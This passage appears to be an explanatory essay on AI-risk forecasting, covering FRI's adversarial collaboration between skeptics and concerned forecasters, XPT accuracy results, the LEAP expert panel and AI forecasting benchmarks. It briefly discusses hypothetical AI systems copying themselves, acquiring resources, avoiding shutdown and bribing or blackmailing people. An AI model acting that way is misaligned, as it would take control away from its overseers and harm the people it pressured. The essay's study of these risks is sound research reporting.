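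The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A skeptic with the alias Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. The combined probability of a positive finding was 22%, so the expected gap was a little under 22 points. On the logarithmic measure, the crux would remove 5.35% of their disagreement.

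The table gives the median answers for five questions. Each median may come from a different person, so the figures in a row won't necessarily average out as they did in the example.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
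| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The superforecasters' median reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers declare war | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The two sides had different near-term expectations, with the concerned group considering a positive finding by evaluators 25 times as likely as the skeptics did. But even if both sides knew what the evaluators would find, most of the gap would remain. In the XPT too, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years while disagreeing about extinction. Faster economic growth and a US law requiring tests before AI systems are deployed were popular topics, but neither would change the estimate of the median participant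 in either group.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. The skeptics' low estimates therefore guaranteed that they would expect to learn little. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the value of the evaluator question for the skeptics using the concerned group's estimate of the event's probability, and the median rose about 120-fold. If the concerned group is right about the next few years, the skeptics could change their estimates much more than they expected.

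The figures are also fragile. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate of the risk to 37% if this happened. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. One concerned participant said 90% and another 6%. Each side had only eleven people, so many of the rankings could be due to chance, though the questions at the very top of the concerned group's list held up when the researchers resampled the data.

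The study collected no forecasts that assumed more than one event, so it couldn't show how several surprises together would change anyone's mind. A conditional tree can show this. The first branch might divide futures by whether evaluators find dangerous abilities, and the next by whether governments respond. Each fork has probabilities, and each path ends with an estimate of the risk. FRI began a separate project to build such a tree from AI experts' forecasts and choose the branches that are most informative about the risk. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner had proposed a similar method, which uses a cluster of small, scorable questions to approach a big question that nobody can score.

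### Different expectations for the long term

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

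The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting a delay. A long tail of important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Machines might take much longer to master physical work than mental work, and businesses and governments might be slow to adopt them. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would be developed by 2100 but not widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that an AI would not need robots if it could act through computer systems or by bribing and blackmailing people.

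At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years. These were extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 out of 10, whether through accidents, misuse or the AI's own aims.

| When AI first causes one of these harms | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
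| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of serious harm and the skeptics gave 30%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about timing. One skeptic, James, said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the list treats very different harms as equal. It includes a surveillance state that makes most people miserable, and the skeptics thought that kind of outcome slightly more likely than the concerned group did. Yet the concerned group put the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 at 12%, while the skeptics put it at about 0.02%. The groups were also far apart when FRI asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.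 The median was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics, so the argument wasn't mainly about whether a few people would survive a disaster.

A second long-term disagreement was about what goals an advanced AI would have. Skeptics thought the range of possible goals was huge and few would give an AI a reason to wipe out humanity. Concerned participants thought that acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would help an AI achieve almost any ambitious goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence, and that humans could die as a side effect. Skeptics accepted that this was possible but wanted evidence of it in real systems.

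The participants disagreed about how likely very fast economic growth was and what it would mean for AI risk. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. Across the two groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that AI was becoming dangerously capable, and others as a sign that people had managed to control AI.

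### Slow change or a new species

The two groups disagreed because they reasoned differently. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions of technological upheaval often fail. They relied heavily on base rates, as superforecasters learn to do. The concerned group thought no past case resembled AI closely enough for base rates to help, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. When they looked for a precedent, they tended to choose the arrival of humans, which drove large mammals extinct on most continents.

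One concerned participant, Teshi, noticed that the two sides were multiplying different probabilities. Suppose a skeptic thinks that extinction requires five things to go wrong and gives each a one-in-four chance if the earlier ones have happened. The risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Someone else thinks that survival requires three things to go right and gives each a 90% chance. The risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The inputs are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' starting medians, even though each person's judgements about the individual steps are fairly ordinary. Most of the difference comes from whether each person treats survival or extinction as the normal outcome.

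Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whether this was a difference in worldview. One asked whether concerned people also trusted long arguments on other subjects, because if they didn't, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why the future will be different, so the position itself might require long arguments. The first reader agreed but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. That point would be stronger if the skeptics had earned their records on questions like this one rather than mostly on short-range political ones.

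Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. Among the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. The median skeptic would learn nothing from that change in the researchers' views. One skeptic, Gus, said that since the researchers' reasoning didn't convince him now, he was not sure why he should follow them if they changed their minds.

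In the XPT, experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, but the gap was widest for AI. So general caution about dramatic predictions probably explains some of the gap, while something about AI makes it wider. A plausible reason is the lack of precedents for AI, since people estimating the risk of nuclear war can consult decades of history. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether a similar collaboration on another subject would also end in stalemate.

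### No risk of being proved wrong

In the journal article on the XPT, Karger and colleagues proposed a psychological explanation for the participants' failure to converge. That failure would be puzzling if participants were ideal reasoners who carefully updated on each other's evidence. It is less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do this more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

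The first of these findings also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous in twenty years should give unusual forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for next year. The second finding is better evidence of bias, though of a common kind.

Both findings concern only the people most worried about AI, but the lack of feedback affects everyone. A forecaster who puts the risk by 2100 at 0.1% is as safe from embarrassment as one who says 25%. The skeptics' numbers were also rough. One skeptic in the 2023 study started at 0.000001%, but saw about a 50% chance of changing this estimate within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The skeptic took this as a sign that the estimate was already too low and multiplied it by ten. Later the skeptic multiplied it by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Another skeptic doubled an estimate because most other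 people's were higher.

The two sides may still differ in how much they have to lose. The reader who doubted long arguments pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas superforecasters could raise their estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3% with little personal loss. This justifies examining the concerned group's reasoning more closely, but it does not show that their estimate is wrong. Superforecasters also have a reputation to protect, and they looked mainly to each other for signs that they should worry.

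Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration". Most of its cruxes resolve in 2030, which will provide some of the missing feedback. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that even then, it will be unclear how much more trust a group that was right about AI in 2030 deserves about 2100.

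## How accurate experts, superforecasters and AI systems have proved

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts that September. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

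| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results favour the experts' view of AI progress, but not decisively. The experts' probability was 2.3 times the superforecasters' on MATH and 3.7 times on the olympiad. Multiplying all four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this assumes that the four results were independent, and the same rapid improvement in language models produced all of them. If they count as one surprise, the averages favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1, which is weak evidence.

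The experts also overestimated progress in climate technology, by more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected technology in general to move quickly. There were too few questions to tell how much of their success came from that expectation and how much from insight into AI.

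Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The experts in Tetlock's 2005 book had also lost to similar rules.

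FRI had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This was a weak test, because the participants differed little in measured skill, and a score that combines forecasts about hydrogen prices and mathematics benchmarks might hide a relationship specific to AI.

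### Progress and risk

Someone can badly underestimate AI progress and still be right about the risk. The risk by 2100 depends on both the chance that very capable AI arrives by then and the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe. The skeptics in the 2023 study gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, yet put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. If all of that risk comes from very capable AI, their forecasts imply that such AI has about a 0.13% chance of causing a catastrophe, so being certain of its arrival would raise their estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%. AI winning an olympiad medal in 2025 is evidence about when very capable AI will arrive, but it is weak evidence about what that AI will do.

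The speed of AI progress may also matter because people will have less time to prepare if AI improves quickly. Forecasters can estimate how much speed matters, and FRI has since asked them to.

### LEAP

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. It regularly asks more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public for forecasts about AI. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. About a quarter of the industry experts are from five leading companies. In the first three surveys, experts from different fields gave similar forecasts. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than the others, despite their reputation for doubting rapid progress.

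The first report wrongly stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days. FRI corrected the wording after a reader noticed that the survey had asked what share of panellists would choose that scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. Someone who was almost certain that most of the panel would choose a slower scenario could still expect 23% to choose the rapid one. The answers were predictions of a vote, which can't be converted into probabilities without further information.

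The early results repeat the pattern of the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, so ability had risen less than the score. The score still came about five years earlier than the median forecast.

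In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a panel member who has argued since March 2025 that human-level AI could arrive by 2030, compared a wider set of forecasts with events. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment so far. The skeptics of 2023 would have predicted this because they thought businesses and governments would be slow to use capable AI, but their argument was about decades and this test covers only eighteen months.

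Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that he had been "underwhelmed by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters" on AI capabilities. He thought documenting their mistakes was useful but finding people worth trusting was more useful, and said FRI was using LEAP to identify the best AI forecasters. He had also been surprised by how few experts in industry and policy shared AI company leaders' expectations. Without enough people who share those expectations on the panel, FRI can't fairly compare their views with those of other experts.

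### How the panel's views have changed

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of its first questions in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026. Panellists rated how much AI would have affected society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as the credit card, and 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

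On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. The median superforecaster thought that by 2028 an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while the median expert said 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this happens, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. FRI defined AGI as a system that can outperform excellent professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

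Even these forecasts may underestimate how fast AI is improving. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest tasks at which AI had an 80% success rate took people about an hour and a half. Superforecasters expected that length to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and experts expected 3.4. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

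The ninth survey wave, in May and June, covered catastrophic risks again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, depending on how quickly AI advances by 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
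| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The fivefold difference by 2100 gives a rough idea of how much an error about the speed of AI progress could matter. Someone who gives the rapid scenario a one-in-five chance and the slow one the rest would have an overall estimate of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. Learning that progress is rapid would raise it to 10%, nearly three times as high. If the superforecasters' XPT estimate of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe rose in the same proportion, it would reach about 6%, still half the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave. This calculation assumes that the world is already in the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best people at physical as well as mental work, which high benchmark scores do not establish.

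The same table is a reason to doubt the XPT experts' figure. LEAP's much larger panel gave 10% even when assuming rapid progress, which is lower than the figure the XPT's thirty or so AI specialists gave without that assumption. The two questions had nearly the same wording, so the most likely explanation is that unusually worried people joined the XPT, as its critics suspected.

Superforecasters thought a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, was more likely than experts did. They put the chance at 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Both superforecasters and experts saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey ended, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access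 to two models, but this did not count because the models were already on the market.

A tenth wave covered the possible benefits of rapid AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, these include ten more years of life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate.

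### A 5% chance of a Millennium Problem

A striking recent miss concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical challenges for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000 (Fortune, 2026). Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that top human and AI forecasters had that summer given AI only a 5% chance of solving one in 2026.

By then an AI system had solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations of fluid flow can ever break down. OpenAI released the solution on 8 September. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI's agents found a case in which the equations break down, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out, and the company checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step.

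In the ordinary sense of "solve", then, the event had already happened. Whether the 5% forecast was a bad one depends on the wording of the original question, which Alexander neither quotes nor links to. LEAP's question on the subject was a different one, since panellists answered it in 2025 and it covered 2027, 2030 and 2040, but it shows how much the wording can matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, whatever he thought of AI's mathematical ability. Under that rule, OpenAI's solution can't count before late 2028, and 5% for 2026 would have been too high.

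The median LEAP forecast for 2030 was about 20% in both groups. These may prove reasonable as forecasts of the Clay Institute's decisions, since the institute took seven years to accept the only earlier solution. Mayland gave 40%, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Mayland thought other forecasters had given that remark too little weight.

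Forecasts with looser wording did badly too. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd also admits to having given only a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. A single event forecast at 5% proves little, because one in twenty such events should happen. But forecasters have now underestimated AI on mathematics benchmarks, the olympiad and research problems, which is stronger evidence.

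### AI systems as forecasters

Superforecasters underestimated AI, which was meanwhile catching up with them at forecasting. Tetlock took part in two early studies of AI forecasting. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) found that the combined forecast of twelve language models was about as accurate as that of a crowd of ordinary forecasters. In *AI-augmented predictions*, people could consult a language model as they made forecasts. When one unusual question was excluded, people whose assistant was prompted to reason like a superforecaster were 41% more accurate than people given a weaker model that offered no specific forecasting advice. An assistant designed to give noisier advice still improved accuracy by 29%. The models in these studies are now far out of date.

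On 2 July 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) described founders of forecasting companies who reported enormous profits, in one case turning $35 into $2 million on a prediction market. These reports are weak evidence because people who lose money seldom publicise it. Two weeks later, FRI responded with results from ForecastBench, its ongoing comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

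The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above that median on the market questions. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the other two companies, too high to reject the assumption of equal accuracy. This result does not prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, and the institute claimed only "likely" parity.

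Even the superforecasters had not expected this so soon. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that their median date for AI to beat the benchmark was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median, although many superforecasters added that the milestone would mean little.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. FRI adjusts statistically for differences between those questions and the newer ones that AI systems answer, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its complaint is supported by Tetlock's tournament, where teams and frequent updaters did best. The benchmark therefore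 probably understates what superforecasters can do. FRI planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also suspected that some AI systems were copying market prices, which the benchmark supplies with each market question. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined more than 400,000 forecasts and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. None did clearly better after correcting for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Without the price, FRI's own test models scored barely better than someone who always answers 50%. Copying is a good reason to distrust most of the leaderboard, but the superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so it is a poor reason to think that the humans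 were at a disadvantage.

Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by running new contests between its professional forecasters and bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thinks they are close, because a model can do a week of research in half an hour and so depends less on judgement.

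Better AI forecasters would not necessarily settle the dispute about AI risk. Alexander reports that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as everyone else has. They have also been worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Any search for cruxes depends on such questions. FRI researchers told Alexander that AI systems were probably still behind top superforecasters on these. FRI is now testing the systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

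### What Tetlock himself has said

On a panel that Harvard Kennedy School wrote up in June 2026, Tetlock called it "strange" to spend so much time improving human judgement when AI "may soon be very close to, or beyond, the best humans". The write-up includes no comment from him on whether superforecasters or AI specialists deserve more weight on the risk of extinction. Around the end of 2025 he wrote about LEAP for Bloomberg. The Forecasting Research Institute paraphrased him as arguing that the debate about AI needs precise predictions that are useful for policy, not overconfident proclamations, which supports scoring superforecasters and AI specialists alike without favouring either group.

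Tetlock's statements relevant to choosing between superforecasters and AI specialists come from papers he wrote with others. In March 2022, he and his co-authors proposed a new kind of tournament that would include both generalists and specialists. Neither that proposal nor the 2025 article on the adversarial collaboration, which he also co-wrote, ranks superforecasters above or below AI specialists on AI risk.
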